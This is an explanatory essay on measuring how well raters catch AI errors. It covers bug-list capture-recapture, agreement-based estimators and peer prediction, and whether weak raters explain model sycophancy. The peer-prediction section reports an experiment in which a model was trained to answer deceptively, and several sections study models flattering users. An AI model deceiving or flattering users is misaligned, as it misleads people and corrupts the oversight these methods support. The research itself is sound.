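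The best agent found 20.8% of the bugs on the list. In every full run, at least 91.9% of the agent's findings were not on the list. If the list were complete, those findings would all be false alarms, and even the best agent would have missed about four-fifths of the bugs.

But most of the extra findings were real. A panel of AI judges, told to demonstrate each bug on realistic input, confirmed 84% of a sample of findings that were not on the list. One of the researchers graded 180 findings without seeing the panel's verdicts and agreed with the panel on 93% of the 131 that both could decide. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best agent, reported about 7,700 findings that were not on the list. At the average confirmation rate, and if few were duplicates, about 6,500 were real. The maintainers would then have fixed at most 27% of the bugs known to exist.

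That 27% isn't a detection rate for programmers, because maintainers may know about a bug and decide not to fix it. They also learn of bugs from users, which raters reading an output cannot do. But the figure does show that when a human-made list serves as the total, people catch 100% of the errors by definition, and anything new that a model finds counts against it.

The agents and maintainers also found different kinds of bugs. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 19% of the agents' findings and 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Failure to handle an input variant the software was supposed to support made up 8% of the findings and 18% of the fixes. Maintainers more often fixed bugs that appear only in a particular environment or when someone views the result on a screen, while the agents mostly read code. A test that draws its errors from either group's list therefore favours that group.

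The PROBE figures also show how much capture–recapture depends on the choice of reviewers. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, reported an average of 2,774 findings per run at medium effort. On average, 57% of one run's findings also appeared in a second run. If every finding is real, two such runs imply a total of 2,774 / 0.57, or about 4,900 bugs. But ten runs together reported 7,472 distinct findings, and even if a third of these are false, 4,900 is too low.

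Luna found only 7.6% of the bugs that the maintainers found. Pairing Luna with the maintainers gives an estimate of 2,774 / 0.076, or about 36,500 bugs, which is more than seven times the estimate from pairing Luna with itself. The new estimate could be too high, because reviewers who look for different things overlap less than independent reviewers would. It could also be too low, because it leaves out bugs that neither Luna nor the maintainers would notice.

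Models from different companies are not independent reviewers. Other models found about 5% of the maintainers' bugs that none of nine Luna runs had found, and 87% of those that all nine had found. Because two AI reviewers will find many of the same bugs, they will make each other's detection rates look too high, just as two similar raters will.

Paina and colleagues also tried to estimate the total number of bugs from how quickly new fixes slowed down. They fitted three standard curves, which matched the 18 months of data about equally well. Depending on the curve, maintainers would eventually fix about 13,000, 15,000 or 748,000 bugs. The researchers conclude that the data place no upper limit on the number of bugs.

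A minimum count of the errors is easier to establish than the exact total, and it is enough to set an upper limit on the share that raters catch. The investigator can pool errors found by reviewers who work in different ways, such as raters, a specialist, a model and someone who runs the code, and have a competent person confirm each one. If the raters flagged 40 real errors and the others found 80 more, there are at least 120, so the raters caught at most a third. Each further confirmed error that the raters missed lowers that limit.

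## Estimating competence without an answer key

Agreement among judges, whether raters or models, can show which are more accurate if at least three judges label the items and their mistakes are unrelated. This method needs neither an answer key nor an adjudicator, so it can be applied to tasks on which the model may already beat every available expert. The estimates may be less reliable on those tasks, however, because people may be most likely to share mistakes there.

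### Estimating the labels and the error rates together

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, dealt with patient records, which contain errors that nobody can check against the patient's true response. Their model treats each item's true label as unknown and gives each judge a separate error rate for every way of mistaking one label for another. It assumes that judges' mistakes are independent of one another given the true label.

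Anyone who knew the true labels could count each judge's errors, and anyone who knew the error rates could work out the most probable labels. The EM algorithm starts with neither and goes back and forth:

1. Guess the labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each judge's error rates as if the guess were right.
3. Recalculate how probable each label is, giving more weight to judges with low error rates.
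4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose the current estimates put a model at 90% accuracy and two raters at 80% and 70%, with two equally common labels. The model marks an answer right and both raters mark it wrong. In step 3, the odds that the answer is right are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.3 / 0.7) = 0.96

so the answer is almost as likely to be right as wrong. A majority vote would simply have sided with the raters.

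### Three judges and two labels

With three judges and two labels, a formula can replace the repetition. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses it to estimate the accuracy of cheap sources of training labels, such as crowd workers and simple programs. In the simplest case, the labels are equally common and each judge is equally accurate on both.

Let s = 2 × accuracy − 1, so that guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1. For each pair of judges, let c be the share of items on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. If their mistakes are independent,

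c12 = s1 × s2

To see why, score a judge +1 for a right label and −1 for a wrong one. The average score is s. Multiplying two judges' scores on an item gives +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree, so the average product is c. If the two scores are independent, their average product equals the product of their averages.

Three judges form three pairs, which give three equations for three unknowns. Multiplying c12 by c13 and dividing by c23 leaves s1 squared, so

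s1 = √(c12 × c13 / c23)

For the model at 90% accuracy and the raters at 80% and 70%, the values of s are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The pair values are 0.48 for the model and the first rater, 0.32 for the model and the second rater, and 0.24 for the two raters. Without using any true labels, the formula gives √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8 for the model, which corresponds to 90% accuracy.

### When the raters share mistakes

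Now suppose the two raters picked up the same misconception from the same training. Their accuracies are still 80% and 70%, but both are wrong on 12.5% of items instead of the 6% expected if their errors were independent. Their pair value rises from 0.24 to 0.50. The model's errors are still unrelated to theirs, so the other two pair values stay the same.

| | True accuracy | Estimate if mistakes are independent | Estimate if the raters share mistakes |
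| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 90% | 90% | 78% |
| First rater | 80% | 80% | 93% |
| Second rater | 70% | 70% | 79% |

The gap between the model and the first rater goes from +10 points to about −16. The formula attributes the raters' extra agreement to skill, so the model looks less competent because it doesn't make their mistakes. Swapping the roles reverses the error, and a rater at 90% would appear to be at 78% next to two models that share mistakes. Adding more items won't fix either error, because both come from the formula's assumption.

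Raters who are lenient in the same way can also distort the result. Suppose two raters each catch 60% of wrong answers and approve 95% of right ones, and their mistakes are otherwise independent. If half the answers are wrong, each rater is 77.5% accurate. The formula estimates 83% for each rater and 84% for a model that is actually 90% accurate, so a true gap of 12.5 points appears to be about 1 point.

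Dawid and Skene's model can handle such leniency because it gives each judge a separate error rate for each label. But with three judges and two labels, it has seven unknowns and the data supply only seven independent frequencies, which leaves none to test the independence assumption. A fourth judge makes a test possible because, in the simple model, the products c12 × c34, c13 × c24 and c14 × c23 should be equal. A clear difference means that some judges share mistakes. The test would still not detect a misconception that all four hold.

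### When most judges are wrong

The formula gives s1 squared, so it doesn't determine whether s1 is positive or negative. Judges with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% agree with each other exactly as often as judges with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%. Fu and colleagues resolve this by assuming that the judges are better than random on average. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes a version of Dawid and Skene's method that uses whichever solution agrees better with the majority vote.

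On items that most people get wrong, this rule picks the wrong solution. Suppose the model is still right 90% of the time, but a misconception leaves one rater right on only 20% of the items and the other on only 30%. If the mistakes of all three are otherwise independent, the estimates are 10% for the model and 80% and 70% for the raters.

The method therefore measures how well each judge matches a consensus, which is a measure of competence only if the consensus is mostly true. That assumption is reasonable for questions about a culture's customs, which are arguably whatever its members broadly agree they are. In *Test theory without an answer key*, Batchelder and Romney (1988) developed a related model for yes-or-no tests, following earlier work on how well informants know their own culture, and found that a fairly small group of respondents is enough to reconstruct the answer key accurately.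 The assumption is harder to justify for questions such as the right dose of a drug, where the answer doesn't depend on what most respondents believe.

### How far models share mistakes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much the errors of nine models from seven developers overlap. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o, are long out of date. The models labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority label of 100 human annotators.

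All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.39. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Even when all nine models agreed on a label, the label was wrong 9% of the time. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* points out that a measure of uncertainty based on vote splits assigns zero uncertainty to these mistakes.

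Combining the votes with Dawid and Skene's method gave 70.7% accuracy, slightly worse than the 72.0% from a plain majority vote. On another task, which had two labels, the method was slightly better than a majority vote (89.5% against 88.7%). The average error correlation on that task was 0.33. If three judges had that correlation and were each 85% accurate, the three-judge formula would estimate each judge's accuracy at about 90.5%.

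Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the models. The comparison favours people because the answer key was the human majority, so any misconception most annotators held counted as correct. Kohli also simulated the human panels by drawing labels at random from each item's pool, which ignores any tendency of particular people to repeat the same mistakes across items. The result is therefore stronger evidence that models share mistakes than that human raters make independent ones.

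### Separating difficulty from severity

Dawid and Skene's model also treats all items with the same true label as equally hard. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, gives each item its own difficulty. In its simplest form, the Rasch model,

ln(chance of a right answer / chance of a wrong answer) = ability − difficulty

Suppose one rater gets 60% of items right at difficulty +1, and another gets 75% right at difficulty −0.5. Under the ordinary Rasch model, their abilities are 1.4 and 0.6. On items of difficulty 0, the first would score about 80% and the second about 65%, so the rater with the lower raw score is the better one. Correcting for difficulty matters if a developer sends hard items to particular people. It requires enough overlap between the raters' items to put the difficulties on one scale. The model also still needs an answer key, because it estimates competence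 from answers scored as right or wrong.

The many-facet Rasch model works with ratings instead and needs no key. It predicts how likely a rater is to give an output one score rather than the score just below it:

ln(chance of score k / chance of score k − 1) = output quality − strictness of the criterion − rater severity − rater's threshold for k

If an average rater is equally likely to give an output a 5 or a 6, a rater whose severity is one unit higher chooses the 6 27% of the time. The thresholds allow for raters who avoid the ends of the scale.

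*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2025) applies this model to 6,312 ratings from OpenAI's early RLHF research. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of 639 news articles from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 17 versions of language models, human writers, and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also stuck to the middle of the scale.

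T5, trained without RLHF, had the highest raw average of the language models. After the adjustment, two RLHF models ranked above everything else, including the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish explain that severe raters had scored the higher-ranked of the two.

They call this a proof of concept, and the new ranking should be treated with caution. They fitted the model separately to each source of summaries because they could not estimate a version covering all the sources. Severity is relative, so each fit needs its own zero point. If different raters scored different sources, the zero points may not match, which could explain part of the change in ranking.

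The adjusted scores don't measure whether the raters were right. Adding one unit to every rater's severity and one to every output's quality changes none of the predictions, so the model can't detect leniency that all the raters share. If most of them miss an invented fact in a summary, the model estimates the summary's quality as high. A rater who regularly catches such errors gives lower scores than her colleagues, and the model may treat her skill as severity and adjust her scores upwards.

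### Peer prediction

Peer prediction rewards an answer for helping to predict other people's answers. Researchers developed it to encourage honest reporting when nobody can check the truth, and Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. A small model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without seeing another participant's answer and then after seeing it. The participant whose answer the expert saw, called the source, receives

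score = ln P(other's answer, given the source's answer) − ln P(other's answer)

If the source's answer raises the estimate from 10% to 20%, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69. Participants take turns in both roles. The reasoning is that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while someone who gets it wrong can't as easily predict the right answer.

Qiu and colleagues prove that being honest is the best strategy when everyone else is honest, if participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how answers are related. No other equilibrium gives a higher average reward. The same is approximately true when their beliefs differ, as long as there are enough participants and experts from one population. The proofs don't cover participants who collude.

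The experiments used language models as participants and 37,079 questions from 85 subjects. In one experiment, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters. Asking the expert model, or one with 7 billion parameters, to judge the answers directly worked less well.

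Small experts also distinguished honest from deceptive answers better than large ones did. According to the researchers, an expert that can't solve the problem relies more on the source's answer, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more and earns a lower score. They found a similar pattern with the story-question model that Wen and colleagues had trained with RLHF.

The scores were less successful at identifying correct answers. The table gives their correlation with correctness across individual answers.

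| Size of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues note that correlations between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low. This can explain small correlations but not negative ones. With the largest expert, wrong answers scored higher on average than right ones. When they averaged within subjects first, the correlation with accuracy was 0.80 for mathematics and 0.82 for biology, but 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge.

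Deceptive participants could also outscore honest ones if there were enough of them. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored below the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored above them. With a much smaller expert, honest participants still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were.

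Peer prediction therefore measures how informative an answer is about other answers. That may track competence, but it yields a ranking rather than an accuracy, so it can't give a competence gap in percentage points. None of these experiments compared human raters with models. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by testing several candidates on a small set of tasks with known answers, so in practice the method still needs a small answer key.

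### Anchoring the estimates with a small keyed sample

A small sample with known answers can expose a bad estimate. In the example where the raters share mistakes, the model would score about 90% on 100 such items, with a standard error of 3 points. That is four standard errors above the 78% from the formula. The measured gap between the model and the first rater would be about +10 points, with a standard error of 5. This is modest evidence that the model is ahead and strong evidence against a gap of −16. The labels in the sample must be correct.

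A keyed sample can also correct a judge's labels on a much larger set. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test whether a model's error rate is below a chosen limit, using a few human labels and many labels from an AI judge. The same algebra works for a human rater. If D is the judge's detection rate, F the false alarm rate and R the share of outputs that are wrong, then

share flagged = F + (D − F) × R

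R = (share flagged − F) / (D − F)

Suppose a rater catches 60% of errors, wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs, and flags 16% of 10,000 outputs. The model's error rate is then (0.16 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 20%, not 16%.

The investigator has to estimate D and F from the keyed sample, which adds uncertainty. If 20 of 100 keyed outputs are wrong, the detection rate rests on those 20 and has a standard error of 11 points. These are the resulting standard errors for the model's error rate:

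| Data used | Standard error |
| --- | --- |
| 100 keyed outputs alone | 4.0 points |
| Corrected flags on 10,000 outputs | 5.4 points |
| Both, weighted as well as possible | 3.2 points |

Used alone, the correction is worse than ignoring the rater's 10,000 labels. Feng and colleagues derive how far D must exceed F for the correction to help. With a judge who catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 2% of correct outputs, the standard error would fall to about 2.1 points. They also show that a test using estimated values of D and F is always less powerful than one using the true values, and that a larger keyed sample narrows this difference.

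*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates R, D and F together from both sets of labels. It restricts D and F to ranges that are plausible given the keyed sample, which keeps the estimates from becoming extreme when keyed labels are scarce. On two real datasets, about toxic comments and unsafe model outputs, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods. Grouping the outputs by the judge's confidence and estimating separate rates for each group increased the reduction to about 30% at best.

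The restriction introduces a bias if the true rates lie outside the ranges. Shen and colleagues show that when a model is rarely wrong, misestimating the false alarm rate F does much more harm than misestimating the detection rate D. For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, an error of one percentage point in F biases the result 19 times as much as the same error in D. Keyed samples for accurate models therefore need plenty of correct outputs as well as wrong ones.

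A developer with several judges can use the keyed labels to correct all the judges or to select the best few. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compares these two uses of a limited number of labels and favours correcting all the judges.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates can depend on the outputs it reads, so in general they can't be carried over from one AI agent to the next. Nor could the error rates of Wen and colleagues' story raters be carried over from the model before RLHF to the model after it. Suppose the detection rate of the rater in the last example falls from 60% to 35% after the developer retrains the model, while the model is still wrong 20% of the time. She now flags 11% of outputs, and correcting that figure with her old rates gives an estimated model error rate of 11%. Retraining would appear to have removed nearly half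 of the model's errors, when it had only made them harder for her to detect. A new keyed sample, drawn at random from the retrained model's outputs, would reveal the drop in her detection rate.

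## Why most comparisons never measure rater weakness

Developers can measure their raters' weaknesses with a keyed sample. People who blame a model's errors on weak raters usually argue without one:

1. The model makes more errors in domain A than in domain B, or flatters its users more there.
2. Its raters are weaker in A.
3. So weak rating caused the difference.

Counting the model's errors is enough to check the first premise, but checking the second requires data on the raters' accuracy in both domains, which hardly anyone has. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the model may have made more errors in domain A before any rater saw its outputs.

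Many versions of this argument concern sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user when it shouldn't. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) observe in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that researchers usually attribute sycophancy to human preferences, and that many repeat this explanation without testing it.

The first premise can also be an artefact of the scoring. SycEval, a test of sycophancy, challenges a model's answers to mathematical and medical questions. *FIGS* (2026) points out that its overall rate counts every change in correctness, including changes from a wrong answer to a right one. Suppose a model gives up 20% of its right answers when challenged and corrects 60% of its wrong ones. Its "sycophancy" rate is 24% in a field where 90% of its first answers are right and 40% in a field where half are right, although it responds to challenges in the same way in both.

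### What people use instead of a measurement

Some comparisons infer rater accuracy from a domain's reputation for difficulty instead of measuring it. That reputation mostly reflects how hard questions are to answer, not how hard answers are to judge, so medicine being harder than cooking doesn't mean raters are worse at judging medical answers. Other comparisons rely on raters' credentials, but these need to be validated on the kind of item being rated.

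Higher-paid raters can be less accurate than lower-paid ones. A developer might pay generalists $20 an hour to judge recipes and doctors $150 an hour to judge diagnoses. The doctors could be less accurate at their task than the generalists are at theirs, because the developer pays more where skill is scarce and the work is hard.

Disagreement among judges can depend on the replies they are judging as well as on their knowledge, so it doesn't isolate rater weakness. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) reports how often AI tutors gave in to misconceptions in different school subjects, and how often AI judges disagreed about the tutors' replies. Economics had one of the highest sycophancy rates (16.9%) and the most disagreement (15.2%), while biology had the lowest sycophancy rate (10.4%) and tied for the lowest disagreement (8.6%). This doesn't establish that the judges were weaker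 in economics, because the disagreement was concentrated on replies that mixed empathy, hedging and correction. It may reflect what the tutors wrote more than what the judges knew. Low disagreement doesn't establish competence either, since judges can make the same mistakes.

The weakest substitute for measuring raters' competence is inferring it from the model's errors. Someone notices that a model is bad at law, infers that its raters were bad at law, and then blames the raters for the model's errors. This reasoning is circular, and anyone using it would conclude that the raters were weak in whatever field the model did worst in.

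### How many errors survive rating

A simple model shows why errors alone can't reveal the raters' ability. Assume that training removes exactly the errors raters catch and adds no new ones. Then

remaining error rate = starting error rate × (1 − detection rate)

| | Starting error rate | Detection rate | Remaining error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First example, domain A | 30% | 60% | 12% |
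| First example, domain B | 10% | 60% | 4% |
| Second example, domain A | 30% | 80% | 6% |
| Second example, domain B | 12% | 50% | 6% |

In the first example, the final model makes three times as many errors in A as in B, though the raters are equally good in both domains. In the second, the raters miss 20% of errors in A and 50% in B, and the final model's error rates are the same.

The model can even end up with more errors in the domain where the raters are far better. Its error rates would also be 12% in A and 4% in B if it started at 60% in A with raters who catch 80% of errors, and at 5% in B with raters who catch only 20%.

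Starting error rates can differ between fields for reasons unrelated to raters. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the objectives used in training would produce errors even if the training text contained none. If some fields are more prone to such errors, their starting rates will be higher.

Knowing the starting rate is enough to solve the formula for the detection rate only if the assumption about training holds, and Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that it often doesn't. They tested three small open model families whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. For one of them, Tülu 3, they compared the version trained on example answers with the version after preference training. On mathematical and medical questions, the rate at which challenges moved the model from a right answer to a wrong one fell from 50.9% to 45.1%, while the rate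 at which it agreed with users' opinions rose from 84.8% to 92.0%. If both are treated as error rates, the formula gives a detection rate of 11% for the first and about −8% for the second. A negative detection rate is impossible, so preference training must have done something other than remove the errors that raters caught.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses one way this can happen. Roughly, training makes a model more sycophantic if responses that endorse the user's belief earn a higher average reward than those that don't. A small bias among raters can create this difference, and optimisation can then enlarge the bias's effect.

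The Bradley–Terry formula gives an idea of the size. Suppose raters choose the agreeing response in a share q of pairs, and the responses otherwise earn the same reward. Let β be the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. At the theoretical optimum, training multiplies the odds that the model agrees by

(q / (1 − q))^(1/β)

With q = 55% and β = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4. If the model agreed with 20% of false beliefs in domain A and 2% in domain B before training, it agrees with 65% and 13% afterwards. The raters have the same slight bias in both domains, but the model's sycophancy rate rises by 45 points in A and 11 in B. With a much stronger penalty, β = 1, the rate in A would only reach 23%. The final rates therefore depend on the developer's settings as well as the raters.

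### What published comparisons measured

Several studies report errors or sycophancy by field. They establish the first premise and leave the second open.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic suggests, without blaming raters, that Claude's training to be helpful and empathetic makes it harder to stay neutral when users push back and give only their side of a story.

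Pushback can't explain much of the higher sycophancy rate in relationship conversations. Users pushed back in 21% of those conversations and in an average of 15% elsewhere. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% without. If pushback had the same effect in every domain, the extra 6 points of pushback would raise the sycophancy rate by only about half a point, while the rate in relationship conversations was 16 points above the overall rate. One-sided stories may explain more of the difference, and so might weak rating, but Anthropic doesn't report how well anyone judges relationship advice.

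Anthropic then trained newer models on synthetic relationship scenarios, with another instance of Claude grading the responses. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor when giving relationship guidance. Anthropic acknowledges it can't tell how much of this improvement came from the new training data. Even if all of it did, human raters may not have caused the original sycophancy.

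*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) reports factual error rates by topic in real conversations with chatbots. The rate was 60% for mathematics and for dates, 36% for medicine, 28% for finance, and zero for a group covering philosophy, definitions and legal concepts. This order doesn't fit the idea that errors persist where raters have trouble checking, since most questions about dates can be checked with a calendar. But some of the groups may be small. The medical rate of 36.36%, for example, would result from 4 errors in 11 conversations.

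*HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026) uses a larger sample, about 4,000 responses in Arabic. Errors appeared in 49.7% of responses about Islamic knowledge, 47.5% about geography, 46.4% about science and 35.3% about history. The differences are too large to be due to chance, but the subject accounts for only about 1% of the variation in whether a response contains an error. Anyone who blames weak raters for the high rate on Islamic knowledge also has to explain why the rates for geography and science were nearly as high.

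Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, did test people. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, and paired a response that corrected the user with one that agreed persuasively. Five crowd workers judged each pair without internet access. The workers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

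This is direct evidence that people judge some kinds of item worse than others. But Sharma and colleagues defined difficulty by the probability that Claude 2, a model of the time, gave to the misconception being true, so people were less reliable on the misconceptions that Claude 2 rated as more likely. Weak raters could have passed their misconceptions on to the model, or the people and the model could have made the same errors independently. The persuasive responses were also the ones a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts, so they were probably more convincing than most responses raters see at work.

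Sharma and colleagues also examined 15,000 real comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset that had been used to train the company's models. GPT-4 labelled each pair of responses on 23 features, and a statistical model used those labels to predict which response the raters had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of being preferred. Raters also favoured truthful responses. No single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

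*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) took this further by separating cases in which the user deserved agreement from cases in which the user didn't. It used HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (votes by users of a public website) and Community Alignment (choices by annotators in five countries). An AI grader judged whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. The table shows the share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less.

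| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Preferring agreement isn't a fault when the user is right, which makes much of the overall figure harmless. The last row is the most relevant to rater weakness. It shows that Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured agreement with invalid claims, while the other two groups didn't.

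That is close to a comparison of rater pools, but the pools judged different pairs under different instructions. In Chatbot Arena, the two responses usually came from different models, so voters may have favoured a better model that also agreed more. Some of the table's cells could contain little more than 100 pairs, which would give a standard error of about 7 points. The AI grader matched the majority label of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 test examples, and its mistakes may be more common on some kinds of claim than others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these labels, so they can't say whether the voters' preference would have made a model more sycophantic.

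| Comparison | Measured raters' accuracy? | On the items compared? | With the raters who supplied the training data? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude's sycophancy by type of advice | No | – | – |
| Errors by topic in real conversations | No | – | – |
| Errors in Arabic by field | No | – | – |
| Sycophancy by stage of training | No | – | – |
| Choices on 266 misconceptions | Yes | Yes, by difficulty instead of field | Not established |
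| Labels in three preference datasets | Partly, as a preference for agreement | Yes | Yes, at least for HH-RLHF |

Six comparisons are too few to show how often researchers leave raters out of their comparisons. Some of these studies had no reason to measure raters, because they make no claim about them. The problem arises when someone else cites their numbers as evidence that raters are weak.

Three studies from earlier sections come close to measuring rater weakness in other ways. Wen and colleagues measured how well people judged outputs before and after RLHF, but they hired those people for the study. McAleese and colleagues tested the contractors who produced ChatGPT's training data, but almost entirely on code, leaving no second domain for comparison. Jain and colleagues scored raters and an AI on the same sentences, which shows that measuring raters is practical when an answer key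 exists.

### Why the measurement is missing

Preference data don't record which output was true. A crowd worker labeling HH-RLHF chose the response she found more helpful, as though she had asked the question herself. If she picked a friendly answer with a wrong date in it, the label doesn't show whether she missed the error or put helpfulness first, as OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to do. Even if experts determined which response was more accurate, they would be scoring her on a question she wasn't asked.

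Companies also seldom publish who the raters were or how they worked. A researcher who finds many bad labels in one domain can't tell whether the raters lacked knowledge, had two minutes per item, or were at the end of a long shift. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit preference data for bias caused by changes in the raters' state. Such audits are much easier with records of who labelled what and when, but usually only the developer or its contractor has them.

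Outsiders therefore hire and test crowd workers or students, who may be better or worse than the original raters and who work under different rules. By the time a model is public, the developer may also have changed its instructions, its contractor or its pay. In that case, testing the current raters would reveal little about the labels that trained the model.

Answer keys are also most expensive where raters are most likely to be weak. Estimating a rater pool's accuracy to within 5 points takes about 250 items if the true accuracy is 80%. If a key costs $2 per item for general knowledge and $150 for specialised medicine, the totals are $500 and $37,500.

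The expensive answer key will probably also contain more errors, which make raters look weaker than they are. Suppose raters are 75% accurate on true-or-false items in both fields, and the key is wrong on 1% of the general items and 15% of the medical ones. If the key's errors are independent of the raters' errors, the raters score 74.5% and 67.5%. An investigator would wrongly report that they are 7 points weaker in medicine.

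### A design that would answer the question

A sufficient test would need items with known answers, matched in difficulty across both domains, the actual raters working under production conditions, and training runs that differ only in the raters' accuracy.

The items should come from outputs of the model before preference training, because those contain the errors that raters had a chance to remove. The investigator would match the two domains on the model's starting error rate and on how long an expert needs to check an answer. Matching on the raters' accuracy would remove the difference under study. If the investigator uses one set of outputs to choose items on which the model often fails, she needs a fresh set for the test, because some of the first failures were due to chance. She also needs a random sample from each domain, because the matched items may be unusual for their domain.

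The raters should see the items with known answers in their normal queue, with their usual time, tools, instructions and pay, and without knowing which items are tests. For RLHF, the most useful figure is how often they choose the right output over a wrong one, broken down by type of error.

The developer would then train several copies of the same starting model on the same prompts and output pairs, with the same number of labels and settings. One group of runs would use the raters' actual labels. Another would use labels corrected with the key in domain A until they were as accurate as those in domain B. Labels that other people made on the same pairs in less time would imitate weaker raters more realistically than randomly flipped labels, because weaker raters often make the same mistakes.

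Suppose the ordinary runs end with 12% errors in A and 4% in B. If better labels bring A down to 5%, raising label accuracy to B's level closes 7 points of the 8-point gap. If A only falls to 11%, weak rating can explain little of the gap. The investigator would need about 880 test items per condition, or fewer if she used the same items in both, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 12% to 8%. Each condition also needs several runs, because two runs with identical labels can have different error rates.

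Bhattacharjee and colleagues have already carried out parts of this design with AI judges. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, changing only the marking instructions given to an AI judge. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness, one set of instructions emphasised the value and another emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with emphasis on the value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for the others, and the rate was higher for all 20 values. The gap had grown from 1.7 points at 500 steps to 3.0, so it might have kept growing. But the researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. When they used 20 randomly chosen values, emphasis increased inappropriate agreement for some values and reduced it for others.

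Sharma and colleagues varied the judge's accuracy without any training. They asked a model to write sycophantic responses and let a judge pick the best of 4,096. For the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model picked a sycophantic response about 75% of the time, and a perfect judge did so about 25% of the time. A perfect judge picks a truthful response whenever there is one, so in that 25% of cases the model had apparently produced none, and a better rater could not have helped.

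Outsiders can do a cheaper version on public data. They could take preference pairs in which one response is factually right and the other wrong, have experts identify the right one, and calculate how often the original raters chose it in each field. This tests the original raters on the items they labelled, although the result still reflects both their accuracy and the instructions they were given. Outsiders could also test open models such as Tülu 3 before and after preference training to get starting error rates.

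### How much a consistent pattern is worth

One could argue that enough consistent indirect evidence makes an experiment unnecessary. If a model made more errors in 18 of the 20 fields where qualified raters are scarce, pay is low and raters disagree, it would be odd to dismiss the pattern as a coincidence. Several experiments have also caught weak raters letting errors through.

A pattern across 20 fields is unlikely to be due to chance, but a common cause, such as how popular each field is, could still explain it. *HalluHard* (2026) found that every model it tested invented less in Python than in other programming languages, and suggests that models invent more where knowledge is niche. Competent raters are probably also easiest to find for Python. A popular language gives the model more text to learn from and the developer more people to hire, so less popular languages would have both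 more errors and fewer competent raters even if rating made no difference. Studying more programming languages would only repeat the same pattern.

Invented numbers can illustrate how strong this evidence is. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that weak rating does or doesn't cause much of the difference between fields. She expects to see the pattern 90% of the time if it does, and 70% of the time if it doesn't, because hard fields tend to have both more errors and fewer good raters. Seeing the pattern should then raise her confidence from 50% to only 56%. If the fields had equal starting error rates, she might expect the pattern just 20% of the time if weak rating had no effect, and seeing it would raise her confidence to 82%.

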